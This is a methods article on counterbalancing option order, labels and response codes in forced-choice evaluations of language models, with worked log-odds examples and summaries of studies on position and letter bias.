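# Counterbalancing and equivalence testing in forced-choice evaluations of language models

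## What a forced-choice question measures and what can distort the answer

A forced-choice evaluation asks a language model a question and requires it to pick exactly one option from a short list. Researchers use the method to study what a model favours when no answer is correct, such as which of two investments it takes or which of two texts it rates higher. They treat repeated picks in one direction as evidence of a preference. But picks also depend on features of the question unrelated to preference, such as the order of the options and the letters that label them, and for some models and questions these features alone determine the answer. Much of the method consists of arranging the questions so that the effects of these features cancel, then testing whether the remaining difference between the options is large enough to matter.

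### The parts of a question

The prompt below is a variant of one that Buchanan and Foster gave to twelve models in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026).

> Here are two portfolios for one year's savings. Pick the one you prefer.
>
> Option A: expected return 5%, standard deviation 10%.
>
> Option B: expected return 12%, standard deviation 20%.
>
> Answer with a single digit: 1 for Option A, 2 for Option B.

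The *contents* are the two portfolios, one cautious and one bold. The standard deviation measures a portfolio's risk, meaning how far a year's return tends to stray from the expected figure. The *option order* is the position in which each content appears; here the cautious portfolio comes first. The letters A and B are the *labels*. The digits 1 and 2 are the *response codes*, the symbols that the model must output to report its choice. In Buchanan and Foster's own version, the model replies with the letter instead of a separate response code, and the prompt ends with "I choose Option" so that a letter is the natural continuation.

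An *item* is one question with its set of options, and the same item can take many forms. The cautious portfolio could be listed second, labelled B, or selected with the digit 2. These changes don't affect what either portfolio offers, so a chooser guided only by return and risk would pick the same one every time. Order, label and response code are *nuisance factors*, arbitrary features that can change the answer but that the evaluation isn't meant to measure. Each combination of the three is a *cell*.

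*Counterbalancing* means asking every item in a balanced set of cells, so that each content appears first as often as second and carries each label and each code equally often. If appearing first helps the cautious portfolio in one cell, it helps the bold one equally in another, so the position effect cancels in the average (the next section works through the algebra). The remaining effect is the *content effect*, the part of the choice that follows the content through all the cells. In a study of caution, a positive content effect means that the model leans toward the cautious portfolio wherever it appears in the prompt.

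### Two ways to read an answer, and two scales

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then, in ordinary use, draws one at random according to those probabilities. An evaluator can therefore measure the model's choice in two ways.

One way to estimate the probability that a model chooses an option is to send the same prompt repeatedly and count the replies that choose it. If 16 of 20 replies name the cautious portfolio, the estimated probability is 0.80. This method works with any model, but the estimate is noisy. If the true probability is 0.80, an estimate from 20 independent replies has a standard error of about 0.09.

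The other method is to read the model's probabilities directly at the point where the answer begins. Suppose the model gives 0.60 to the token "1", 0.15 to the token "2", and the remaining 0.25 to tokens that are not valid answers. Evaluators usually drop the remainder and rescale, which gives 0.60/0.75 = 0.80 and 0.15/0.75 = 0.20. This takes one pass instead of many samples, but the dropped probability should be recorded separately because it can be large. Buchanan and Foster found that Llama 3.1 70B put about a quarter of its probability on tokens other than the offered letters. A letter can also correspond to several tokens (with and without a leading space, for instance), so they added the probabilities of those tokens together. They could not get probabilities through Anthropic's and OpenAI's interfaces, so they sampled 20 to 50 replies per question from those companies' models.

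The two readings can differ. A reply may open with a remark before naming its option, which makes the first token a poor guide to the model's choice. Because earlier work on letter bias had examined only the first token, *Look at the Text* (2024) compares the two readings and concludes that instruction-tuned models choose more robustly than that work had suggested.

Either way the result is a probability, and analysis often works better with its *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two choice probabilities, measured in nats. Probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20 have a ratio of 4, so the log-odds are ln 4 ≈ 1.39 nats. Even odds give zero, and 0.20 against 0.80 gives −1.39. The probability corresponding to a log-odds value *x* is e^x / (1 + e^x).

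A model computes its token probabilities from raw scores called logits, and at the standard sampling setting the difference between two logits is exactly the log-odds between the two tokens. Log-odds are useful because a nuisance factor that adds a fixed amount to one logit shifts them by that amount, regardless of the options' content. The factor's effect on the probability, however, depends on how strongly the model already favours one option. For example, a push of 0.5 nats towards the first option raises its probability from 0.50 to 0.62 if the model is otherwise indifferent, but only from 0.982 to 0.989 if the model already favours that option's content by 4 nats.

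### Finding no preference

Suppose that 13 of 20 replies favour the cautious portfolio. The estimate is 0.65, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.43 to 0.82. The interval contains 0.50, so the evaluator may report no significant preference. But it also contains 0.80, which would be a strong preference by most standards, so 20 replies are too few to distinguish no preference from a strong one.

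Suppose that 5,150 of 10,000 replies favour one option. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.505 to 0.525, so the preference is statistically significant, but its size in log-odds is only 0.06 nats. If a rate below 0.55 is too small to matter for the evaluation's purpose, the evaluator has good grounds for reporting no meaningful preference.

A result of "no significant preference" means that the data failed to rule out a preference of zero. Concluding that the model has no preference worth caring about requires data that rule out every effect large enough to matter, and researchers must decide beforehand how large that is. Equivalence tests, which a later section explains, check whether the data rule out such effects. The two conclusions remain distinct even in a counterbalanced study, because counterbalancing removes systematic distortion from the estimate but does not make it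 more precise.

### Letter or position: the studies of 2023

The early evidence on nuisance factors came mostly from exams. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 models on three multiple-choice benchmarks and moved every correct answer to the same letter in some tests. On MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question, the open model llama-30B scored 53.1% on the original questions, 68.2% with every correct answer at A and 41.2% with every correct answer at D.

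To find out why, they ran two variants. In one they shuffled the letters, for example to B, D, A, C, so that a letter no longer always marked the same position. In the other they removed the letters and had the model choose among the option texts. They measured bias as the spread in the model's accuracy across the letters assigned to the correct answer. For gpt-3.5-turbo on MMLU this spread was 5.5 points in the standard format, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 without letters. They concluded that the letters cause most of the bias, because the model gives some letter tokens more probability before taking the options' contents into account. Position also had an effect, but an irregular one. Without letters, llama-30B still had a pronounced bias, and in two llama-2 models the imbalance grew slightly on two of the three benchmarks. The shuffling variant gives cleaner evidence, because removing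 the letters also changes the method of reading the model's answer.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, attributed distortion in models' answers to the position of the options. They used the correct answers to find the orders that most raised and lowered the accuracy of GPT-4 and its predecessor InstructGPT. The gap between best and worst accuracy ranged from about 13 to 75 percentage points across tasks. Even on a logic task where GPT-4 normally scored 92.3%, the gap was 13.1 points. Because the orders were chosen to produce extreme results, these gaps bound the effect of reordering and don't estimate the effect of a random order.

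Their explanation is that the model is unsure between its top two or three options, and the options' positions then determine which one it picks. Two findings support this: the gap grew with the model's error rate, and when they asked whether more than one option could well be right, the models answered yes in over 94% of the order-sensitive cases. The explanation has held up well on uncertainty, but the claim about position is harder to accept as it stands. The letters stayed in alphabetical order while the contents moved, so any option that changed position also changed letter.

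Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, studied the problem in questions without a correct answer. They put 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey to 43 models and read the next-token probabilities. Every model showed a substantial bias involving the letter A, and those with a few billion parameters or fewer came close to giving the same answer throughout. When the researchers averaged over the possible answer orders, the responses of the base models (those not further trained to follow instructions) moved towards a uniform distribution whatever the question, even when it was whether the respondent had given birth in the past year, to which most people answer no. The responses of instruction-tuned models varied more from question to question.

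Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues are closer to Zheng and colleagues on the cause, since the bias towards the letter A persisted when they randomised the position of the A option. However, they discuss ordering and labelling biases together and do not say how much each contributes. The cause is still unsettled. In *GYROval*, a benchmark of cultural values, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) treat the direction of the bias as disputed and its size as well established. An evaluator can work with this uncertainty if the design varies order and label separately.

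### Where the distortion bites

The most useful recent evidence on when position matters comes from Buchanan and Foster, who gave seven open-weight models (models whose internals anyone can inspect) three kinds of portfolio question. In the first, one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk. In the second, the model had to trade return against risk. In the third, the two portfolios had equal utility on a scale estimated from the model's own choices. Each question appeared in two layouts with the portfolios swapped, and the researchers counted how often a model picked the same slot both times, which meant that position, not content, had determined the choice. "Position" here means place and letter together, because option A always came first.

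| Kind of question | Choices fixed by position | Range over the seven models | Mean strength of the content preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One portfolio dominates | 0 of 1,260 | 0 | 6.1 nats |
| Return against risk | 0.140 | 0.044 to 0.200 | 4.2 nats |
| Equal utility | 0.420 | 0.267 to 0.589 | 1.8 nats |

Nuisance effects are largest where preferences are weakest. This is a problem for studies of preferences, which mostly focus on questions where a reasonable chooser could go either way, because the answers to others, such as whether a model prefers more money at less risk, are obvious without an experiment. The 0.420 may even be low for true indifference, since the questions meant to involve no preference still showed an average preference of 1.8 nats.

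Part of this pattern follows from the arithmetic of log-odds, because a fixed push toward one letter changes the pick only when the model's preference for the other option is weaker than the push. But the size of the push also varies. When Buchanan and Foster offered each model the same portfolio under both letters, Qwen3 14B favoured one letter by more than 7 nats on average (calculated from their index). Its average position effect on questions with two different portfolios was 1.4 nats. Treating position as a fixed amount added to the log-odds is therefore an approximation, and it is least accurate near indifference.

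Order also affects judgements about texts. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), language models chose between descriptions of products, films and papers. They picked the first-listed text at rates from 0.109 to 0.923 across 27 runs, and where the records allowed a check, order decided the choice for about 42% of the items. A model that always picks the first text scores exactly 0.5 after counterbalancing, the same as a model with no preference. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) excludes DeepSeek from one comparison because of this *position lock*, which a later section discusses.

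The position of the options can change a model's answers to individual questions while barely changing the average. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports that a single fixed arrangement of the options misstated the overall rate of abstaining on a social-bias test by only 0.21 percentage points, yet 7.8% of the items flipped between abstaining and answering when only the option position changed.

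Li, Li and colleagues (2026) suggest in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* that newer and larger models have largely overcome position bias on questions with a correct answer. They placed the correct MMLU answer at each letter in turn and subtracted a model's worst accuracy from its best. When models answered directly, the difference was 15.3 points for the small Qwen3-1.7B and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. It did not fall steadily with size, however. Qwen3-235B had a difference of 12.1 points, nearly twice that of Qwen3-8B. The difference also varied by language. When the models reasoned before answering, it was 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese for GPT-5.2, and 2.9 in English and 29.5 in Arabic for Qwen3-32B.

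Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the difference for most models in English, and Li and colleagues describe models with a built-in extended reasoning mode as nearly immune. These results may not hold for preferences. An exam question that the model can solve resembles the choice with a dominant portfolio, where position had no effect even on small models without reasoning. When Buchanan and Foster had four small models explain themselves before choosing a portfolio, the average position effect grew in all four and changed direction in one. For Gemma 2 9B, it rose from 0.7 to 2.1 nats. Based on that model's sensitivity to return, being in the favoured position had the same effect as adding about 3 percentage points of expected return without the explanation and about 8 with it.

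## Crossing order, labels and response codes for two options

A two-option item has two contents, X and Y, where X is the one that counts towards the property under study. If an evaluator uses the portfolio question to measure caution, X is the cautious portfolio and Y is the bold one. Each version of the prompt gives X one of two places in the list, one of two labels and one of two response codes, and Y gets the others. This makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions. With all eight, the evaluator can work out how much each feature affects the answer. A smaller set can also give a correct content effect, but only if its versions are chosen properly.

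### The eight cells

Each feature gets a sign defined relative to X. Let *o* be +1 when X comes first and −1 when it comes second. Let *l* be +1 when X carries the label A and −1 when it carries B. Let *c* be +1 when the digit 1 selects X and −1 when the digit 2 does.

| Cell | X's place | X's label | X's code | *o*, *l*, *c* | Reversed cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first | A | 1 | +, +, + | 8 |
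| 2 | first | A | 2 | +, +, − | 7 |
| 3 | first | B | 1 | +, −, + | 6 |
| 4 | first | B | 2 | +, −, − | 5 |
| 5 | second | A | 1 | −, +, + | 4 |
| 6 | second | A | 2 | −, +, − | 3 |
| 7 | second | B | 1 | −, −, + | 2 |
| 8 | second | B | 2 | −, −, − | 1 |

Some of these look odd on the page. In cell 3 the prompt reads:

> Here are two portfolios for one year's savings. Pick the one you prefer.
>
> Option B: expected return 5%, standard deviation 10%.
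>
> Option A: expected return 12%, standard deviation 20%.
>
> Answer with a single digit: 1 for Option B, 2 for Option A.

Cell 6 is the same page with the two portfolios exchanged. B is still above A, and 1 still means B. We call the page without the portfolios the *frame*. There are four frames, each with two cells that are reversals of each other.

The last line of the prompt also needs a fixed rule. Here it lists the digits in numerical order, so its layout depends only on the frame. If the evaluator always named the cautious portfolio's digit first, X would have that small advantage in all eight cells, and averaging could not remove it.

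The log-odds of choosing X in any cell can now be written as

log-odds of X = M + O·*o* + L·*l* + C·*c* + OL·*ol* + OC·*oc* + LC·*lc* + OLC·*olc*

where the capitals are effects in nats and the small letters are the signs from the table. M is the mean over the eight cells. O, L and C are the main effects of order, label and code. OL, OC and LC are two-way interactions, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the setting of another, and OLC is the three-way interaction. To find any of them, multiply each cell's log-odds by the matching sign (or product of signs) and average over the eight cells. The order effect, for instance, is a quarter of the sum over cells 1 to 4 minus a quarter of the sum over cells 5 to 8, all divided by two.

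That last division makes every effect a distance from the midpoint. If O is 0.4, putting X first adds 0.4 nats to its log-odds and putting it second subtracts 0.4, so moving X from second to first raises its log-odds by 0.8. Some papers report the distance from the midpoint and others report the full difference, so readers comparing two papers should check which one each reports.

There are eight terms for eight cells, so the formula fits any eight numbers exactly. It assumes nothing about how the model works.

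### What a model blind to content can do

Suppose a model ignores what the options say. Swapping the two texts then leaves its output probabilities unchanged. If it picks the first option with probability 0.83 in cell 1, it does the same in cell 8. But the first option is X in cell 1 and Y in cell 8, so the probability of X is 0.83 in cell 1 and 0.17 in cell 8, and the log-odds of X are +1.6 and −1.6.

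In every frame, a content-blind model must give opposite log-odds in a cell and its reversal. Reversing a cell flips the signs of *o*, *l* and *c* together, which changes the sign of the one-way terms O, L and C and the three-way term OLC. The mean M stays the same because it contains none of these signs, and the two-way terms OL, OC and LC stay the same because their two flips cancel. For the log-odds to reverse exactly, these four terms must be zero, so a content-blind model can have only O, L, C and OLC.

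The three-way term is needed because a content-blind model can have a different bias in each of the four frames, and describing four biases takes four numbers. If a model favours the first option by 1.2 nats in the usual layout (A above B, 1 for A) and has no bias in the other three frames, the formula gives O = L = C = OLC = 0.3, so a quarter of the bias falls in the three-way term. A bias confined to the usual layout is plausible for a system trained on millions of examples of it.

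A mean or two-way interaction that differs from zero by more than noise therefore shows that the model responded to the contents. Averaging over any set of cells that includes the reverse of each cell cancels every content-blind bias, including those the evaluator hasn't thought of. This cancellation also works with plain probabilities, since under such a bias the two in a reversed pair add up to 1 and average 0.5.

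When a model does have a preference, its bias may depend on what it is choosing between, as Buchanan and Foster found with portfolios. The bias still cancels, because both cells of a pair contain the same two contents. If the preference is *p* and the bias in this frame is *b*, the two log-odds are *p* + *b* and *p* − *b*, and their average is *p* whatever *b* is for that item.

The average moves only when the favoured slot helps one content more than the other. If X gains 1.0 nat from it and Y gains 0.4, the log-odds are *p* + 1.0 and *p* − 0.4, which average *p* + 0.3. The design cannot separate that 0.3 from the content effect because it favours X in every arrangement, so the evaluator has to count it as part of that effect.

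### Swapping the order alone

The usual shortcut is to print the question twice with the options in opposite orders, keeping each option's letter and response code the same. This is convenient because "A" can refer to the cautious portfolio throughout the scoring script, but it doesn't remove the biases toward particular letters or response codes.

A model with no preference between the two options might still lean 0.4 nats towards whichever is listed first, 0.9 towards label A and 0.3 towards code 1.

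| Version | Log-odds of X | Probability of X |
|---|---|---|
| Cell 1: X first, A, code 1 | 0.4 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.6 | 0.83 |
| Cell 5: X second, A, code 1 | −0.4 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 0.8 | 0.69 |
| Cell 8: X second, B, code 2 | −0.4 − 0.9 − 0.3 = −1.6 | 0.17 |

The order-only swap uses cells 1 and 5. The model picks the cautious portfolio 83% of the time in one and 69% in the other, which averages 76%, so the evaluator reports a clear preference for caution that the model does not have. Collecting more replies makes this false result look more certain, because the confidence interval narrows around 76%. Reversing all three features uses cells 1 and 8 instead and gives exactly 50%.

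The same mistake can hide a preference. If the model favours the bold portfolio by 1.2 nats and the three leans stay the same, cells 1 and 5 have log-odds of +0.4 and −0.4, or 60% and 40%, and the order-only swap shows no preference. Fitch (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, raises this objection to tests that only swap the order of two conflicting documents, because the model's bias towards one of the two answer words stays in the result.

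Changing an option's label and place together is enough if the evaluator only wants to remove the bias, but it doesn't show which of the two caused it. In *PageRecall* (2026), a system that answers questions from scientific papers chose D, which was also the last option on the page, for 22 of 50 four-option questions. The system was asked again with the texts moved between the lettered slots, and the majority answer was used. This works whether the letter or the place caused the bias. It changed two answers on the development questions, both to the correct one, which is weak evidence of how much the vote helps in general. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) tried to identify the cause by shuffling options together with their letters, but the results varied too widely between models to be conclusive. It then shuffled symbols and texts separately.

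### Averaging log-odds or averaging probabilities

Averaging log-odds and averaging probabilities have given the same answer so far because the model had no preference. They give different answers when it has one. Suppose X has a content effect of 0.5 nats and the frame's total lean is 2 nats. The log-odds of X are 2.5 in one cell and −1.5 in its reversal, and their average is 0.5, the true content effect. The corresponding probabilities are 0.924 and 0.182, which average 0.553. Without any bias, the model would pick X with probability 0.622. Converted back to log-odds, 0.553 is 0.21 nats, less than half the true effect.

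*AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) gives the general version: if an option's score is the sum of a content part and a position part, then averaging log-probabilities over arrangements in which every option appears in every position recovers the content part exactly. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) describes a correction that multiplies each option's probabilities under an ordering and its reversal and returns the option with the larger product. With two options, this is the same calculation as averaging log-probabilities. In the example, X scores 0.924 × 0.182 = 0.168 and Y scores 0.076 × 0.818 = 0.062, and the ratio, 2.72, is e raised to twice the content effect.

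An average probability still has the right direction, and is still 0.5 for a model with no preference. But it understates the size of a preference, and by more when the bias is larger. This matters most in comparisons between averages with different biases. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* reports a case in which Llama 3.1 70B judged product descriptions, some of them its own. Order decided 72% of its choices about its own descriptions and 26% of its other choices. In the raw averages, its own descriptions did worse than other models' by 0.195, even though every pair had appeared in both orders, and an analyst would have concluded that the model dislikes its own writing. Among the items it decided the same way both times, its own descriptions did better by 0.019.

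Log-odds are infinite when all the replies agree, such as 20 out of 20. Evaluators who read token probabilities rarely have this problem, but those who count replies need a way around it.

### Two, four or eight cells

| Design | Cells | Average log-odds over the cells | What the evaluator can tell apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order-only swap | 1, 5 | content effect plus label and code bias | nothing reliably |
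| Full reversal | 1, 8 | content effect in one frame | content from the total bias |
| Order crossed with label, code tied to label | 1, 4, 5, 8 | content effect over two frames | also order bias from label bias |
| Constant product of the three signs | 1, 4, 6, 7 | content effect plus three-way bias | the main effects, if there are no two-way interactions |
| Full crossing | 1 to 8 | content effect over four frames | all eight terms |

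Full reversal is the smallest sound design, with only two cells. It measures the content effect in one frame and the sum of all the biases in that frame, which may be enough for an evaluator who wants only a preference. But opposing biases can cancel out. A model that leans strongly to the first place and equally strongly to the letter B shows no bias in the ordinary frame, and an evaluator can't tell from the two cells that a change of layout would upset this balance.

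Whether a four-cell design works well depends on which cells it uses. In cells 1, 4, 5 and 8, the response code always goes with the label (A is 1 and B is 2), while order and label vary freely. Each cell's reversal is also in the set, so all content-blind bias cancels. This is the natural design when the model answers with the printed letter, because the label and response code are then the same.

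In cells 1, 4, 6 and 7 the product *o* × *l* × *c* is always +1. Across these cells, X is first twice and second twice, labelled A twice and B twice, and coded 1 twice and 2 twice, so all three main effects cancel in the average. Textbooks on experimental design usually recommend this half-design for three two-level factors because it keeps the main effects separate from one another. The experimenter in those textbooks wants to estimate the main effects, but the evaluator here wants the mean. The three-way term has the same sign in all four cells, so it stays in the average. Reversing any of these cells changes the product to −1, so the half-design doesn't include the reversed cells that would cancel the term.

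The model from earlier leans 1.2 nats toward the first option in the usual layout and has no lean in any other layout. Of the four cells, only cell 1 has the usual layout, so the log-odds are 1.2, 0, 0 and 0. They average 0.3 nats, and the mean probability is 57%. The other half, cells 2, 3, 5 and 8, gives −0.3 nats and 43%. A content-blind model therefore looks mildly cautious or mildly bold depending on which half the evaluator runs, and only the eight cells together give 50%.

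A half-design of this sort keeps the reversals if it holds the product of *two* signs constant, because reversal flips both signs and leaves their product unchanged. If it holds one sign constant, or the product of all three, it excludes the reversals.

The full crossing need not take more calls than a smaller design. With 100 items and 40 sampled replies per item, every sound design takes 4,000 calls, whether it collects 20 replies in each of two cells, 10 in each of four, or 5 in each of eight. There is also reason to prefer eight cells. Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, put twenty moral dilemmas to several current models in many logically equivalent forms. Repeated answers to a single form were nearly unanimous, while the variance between equivalent forms was up to ten times larger. A first reply in a new cell may therefore be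 much more informative than a twentieth reply in the same cell, which adds almost nothing. The full crossing does take more calls when the evaluator reads token probabilities, because one call per cell is then enough, and 100 items take 200, 400 or 800 calls.

The full crossing also grows quickly as other features are added. In *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, Brucks and Toubia ran five full-factorial experiments on similarity judgements with GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. They varied order, label, question framing and whether the model had to justify its answer. Framing and justification changed the size of the order and label biases. Didenko and colleagues report that in a design with five two-way factors, GPT-4 chose a single slot up to 91.67% of the time, and that only pooling all 32 prompts resolved this bias.

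Unlike a label, a request for a justification applies to the whole page, so it has no sign from X's side and doubles the number of frames. Each frame that the evaluator uses still needs both of its cells. An evaluator who can't run all 32 versions can therefore run both cells of a few frames and still cancel every content-blind bias, but won't learn how the preference behaves in the frames left out.

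### Four estimates of the content effect

The content effect in a frame is half the sum of a cell and its reversal, and the bias is half their difference. The full crossing has four such pairs, so it gives four estimates of the content effect from non-overlapping data. In the table below, the model has the same three leans as before (0.4, 0.9 and 0.3) and an average preference for X of 0.5 nats.

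| Frame | X first | X second | Content effect | Bias towards the first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with 1, then B with 2 | 2.2 (cell 1) | −1.0 (cell 8) | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| A with 2, then B with 1 | 1.8 (cell 2) | −0.2 (cell 7) | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| B with 1, then A with 2 | 0.2 (cell 3) | 0.6 (cell 6) | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| B with 2, then A with 1 | −0.6 (cell 4) | 1.0 (cell 5) | 0.2 | −0.8 |

The four content effects average 0.5, which is M. The two-way interactions come from the differences between them. The content effect averages 0.7 with A on top and 0.3 with B on top, so OL is half the difference, or 0.2. It averages 0.4 with A tied to 1 and 0.6 with A tied to 2, so LC is −0.1. The average is the same whether 1 or 2 belongs to the first option, so OC is zero.

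An evaluator who had run only one reversed pair would have reported an estimate between 0.2 and 0.8 nats, depending on the frame, even though each pair cancels the content-blind bias. But each of the four estimates uses only a quarter of the data, so its standard error is about twice that of the mean, and moderate differences between frames may be noise.

A large two-way interaction can mean that the model has misread the instructions. Suppose a model prefers X by 2 nats but always answers 1 for the first option and 2 for the second, ignoring the line that assigns the digits. In the two frames where 1 belongs to the first option, the script scores its answers correctly and finds +2. In the other two, it scores them backwards and finds −2. The mean is zero, so the model appears indifferent, but OC is 2 nats, which no content-blind model can produce under the reversed-cell rule.

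A mean near zero therefore calls for a look at the interactions before anyone writes "no preference". (It may also come from a position-locked model, in which case the interactions are zero as well and the main effects are huge.)

### When to separate the response code from the label

In most evaluations, the model replies with the letter printed with its chosen option. This leaves two features to cross, which gives four cells. With a separate response code, the model must also translate its choice into the code, which adds the risk of misreading just described. There is little reason to take that risk if the letters are arbitrary and the evaluator only wants to measure the content effect.

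Some replies are words with meanings of their own, and yes/no questions are the standard example. In "Do you approve? Answer yes or no", the word "no" is the last option, a common English word and a rejection of what the question proposes. Huang separated these by crossing the question's verb (approve or oppose) with the printed order of the two words. On Huang's index, where negative numbers mean a pull towards "no", Anthropic's Claude Sonnet scored −0.32, of which −0.18 came from the order and −0.14 from the word. The smaller Claude Haiku scored −0.86, with −0.33 from the order and −0.53 from the word. GPT-5.5 and two Gemini models stayed within 0.04 of zero.

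The second part still had two possible explanations. The models might favour the word "no", or they might be disposed to reject proposals. To separate these, Huang replaced the words with arbitrary labels. The pull towards rejection fell to about zero for all the leading models, though they still favoured particular labels and list positions. Someone who had asked only yes/no questions could have mistaken an effect of wording and layout for a tendency to refuse in the Claude models. However, the result depends on the set of wordings. With the wording used in the study that first reported the bias, Sonnet's pull was only −0.12, and +0.01 remained after balancing the order (95% interval from −0.12 to +0.16).

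Survey questions raise a similar need, because the original answers ("honest", "not honest") may differ in length or in how likely the model is to begin a reply with them. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, kept the original answers and used a short legend to map them to A and B, ran both mappings and converted the letters back to answers before averaging. The study measured how much the probability that a model answers two questions differently depends on which question comes first. For one pair of questions, a small Qwen model scored −0.56 under one mapping and +0.92 under the other, and the average, +0.18, is close to neither. For 4 of the 13 pairs with letters, the verdict on the hypothesis changed with the mapping. Averaging over both mappings was right, but the separate figures were needed to show how poorly the average described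 the results.

A separate code also helps when the labels carry information, as when the options are named companies or people and the evaluator wants a neutral symbol in the reply. The names are then part of the contents and should stay with them when the order changes. The evaluator should vary both the order and the assignment of codes, and crossing the two takes four cells.

### Varying order and label one at a time

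Many published tests change a single feature and compare the result with that from the original version. *MM-SystemOneBias* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this on a large scale for decision models, which take in text and images and return probabilities over a fixed list of answers without writing any text. It tested eight decision models and five general vision-language models. The order test rearranged the options but kept the letters in place, so A was always on top. The label test kept the options in place and either replaced the letters with numbers or reversed the letters.

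Averaged over the 13 models, the order test changed 14.74% of the choices and the label test changed 9.02%. In the order test, an option that moves also changes its letter, so these figures don't show that place matters more than label. For the 1,495 items with two options (calculated from the study's counts), the order test is a full reversal. Crossing order and label gives four cells, and the study has three of them: the original page, its reversal, and the page with the letters reversed in place. It lacks the cell in which the options change places and keep their letters.

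Three cells are enough to estimate the content effect in the ordinary frame, because they include both of that frame's cells. They separate the order and label effects only if the interaction is zero, and checking that requires the fourth cell. Comparing the original page with the version with reversed letters gives L + OL, the label effect plus the interaction. Subtracting this from the total bias leaves O − OL, the order effect minus the interaction.

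One model in the study shows why the missing cell would be useful. JEV-27B-VL changed 7.12% of its choices in the order test, 2.18% when numbers replaced the letters, and 14.28% when the letters were reversed in place, which also lowered its accuracy by about 8 points. Reversing the letters alone changed more choices than changing letters and places together. The model's order bias and letter bias may work in opposite directions and partly cancel when both change. Or a list that runs from B to A may disrupt its answering, so that the contents have less effect. On two-option items, the missing cell would decide between these explanations. Combined with the reversed-letter results, it gives the effect of the contents when B is on top. That effect should equal the one in the ordinary layout under the first explanation and be smaller under the second.

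*Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) includes the order-only change. The paper trains models to give the same answer when the options are rearranged, then tests them with the letters rotated while the options stay in place (label-only), with the options moved along with their letters (order-only), and with the coupled change used in training. On JudgeBench, a test of judging other models' answers, the trained model was consistent in 79.0% of cases under the label-only change and 45.5% under the order-only change. On PreferenceBench, the figures were 62.8% for label-only, 66.9% for order-only and 87.2% for the coupled change.

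If a model's order and label biases oppose each other, its choices can stay stable when both features are reversed together and still be sensitive to each feature alone. With a content effect of 0.5 nats, a lean of 0.8 away from the first place and a lean of 0.9 towards A, the log-odds for the same option are 0.6 on the ordinary page and 0.4 on its full reversal. Reversing only the letters gives −1.2, and moving the options while they keep their letters gives 2.2. Training that rewards agreement between the ordinary page and its full reversal may leave both biases in place, as long as they offset each other. Averaging those two pages gives the correct content effect here, 0.5 nats, but their close agreement is not evidence that order and letters have stopped mattering.

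## Writing the items and collecting the answers

Counterbalancing can't remove the effect of an option's own wording, because the wording stays with the option in all eight cells and counts towards the content effect. The evaluator has to address it when writing the options. Refusals and misread replies can also leave the collected answers unbalanced, even when the prompts were balanced.

### Writing the options

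Suppose the portfolio question described its options like this:

> Option A: a steady 5% expected return with a standard deviation of only 10%, well suited to careful savers.
>
> Option B: 12% expected return, standard deviation 20%.

A model that picks the first option may favour caution, but it may also favour praise or longer text. Reversing the cells doesn't rule this out, because the praise moves with the portfolio. The version used so far avoids the problem by giving the same two figures in the same order for each option, with no adjectives.

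Some contrasts can't be matched so closely; for example, "decline and explain why" is naturally longer than "help". In that case the evaluator can write half the items so that X is longer and half so that Y is longer, then report the content effect for each half. The evaluator also shouldn't match the options on the property under study, since a test of whether a model prefers polite wording needs options that differ in politeness.

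An item can also require a skill that the evaluator didn't mean to test. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, asked two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters which of two quantities was larger. Both scored about 50% on durations and distances. But these pairs mixed units, such as a year and 200 days, so the models may have failed at converting units rather than at comparing sizes.

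The order of the options needs attention in the question as well as in the list. Kang kept the original wording of old survey questions, one of which begins "Do you generally favor or oppose". It names "favor" first in every version, so averaging across versions can't remove any advantage this gives that option. A new item can leave the options out of the question ("Which do you prefer?") or reverse them there whenever the list is reversed.

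### Choosing labels and codes

An evaluator who reads token probabilities needs response codes that are single tokens. If the codes are 10 and 12 and the model splits numbers into digits, both replies begin with the token "1", so the first token's probability can't show which code the model chose. Of the 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000 that Cacioli used, Llama 3 8B represents 25 as single tokens, while Mistral 7B splits every one, even the single digits, into a leading space and separate digits.

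The check has to use the prompt exactly as the model receives it, including the chat template (the fixed markup that wraps each message), because a space or line break before the answer can change which token represents the letter A. Kang counted results only if both letters were single tokens in that full prompt. One check per set of labels was enough, because the markup just before the answer was the same for every item.

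If answers are collected by sampling replies, the codes can be longer, but short ones are easier to parse automatically. The two codes should be of the same kind, such as two letters or two digits, and have no meaning related to the question.

### Testing the format first

The same model can show different biases in different formats, so a small trial run should come before the main one. Cacioli preregistered the study's prompts and analysis, then found that the planned prompt gave 50% accuracy and that answers followed position. Adding explicit A and B labels and the models' chat template, with the quantities unchanged, raised accuracy to 78.5% for Llama and 74.8% for Mistral. Cacioli concludes that forced-choice tests of instruction-tuned models need explicit labels. That may be right, but the labels and the template were added together, so the template could have caused some or all of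 the improvement.

The labels did not fix the problem in every task. When asked which of two numerals was larger, such as 47 or 83, Llama was right 99.9% of the time. Mistral again followed position and was right 50.0% of the time. Cacioli attributes this to Mistral's training, since both models had the same template and labels. However, both scored above 97% on prompts comparing numerals in another part of the study, which suggests that Mistral's failure depends on the prompt.

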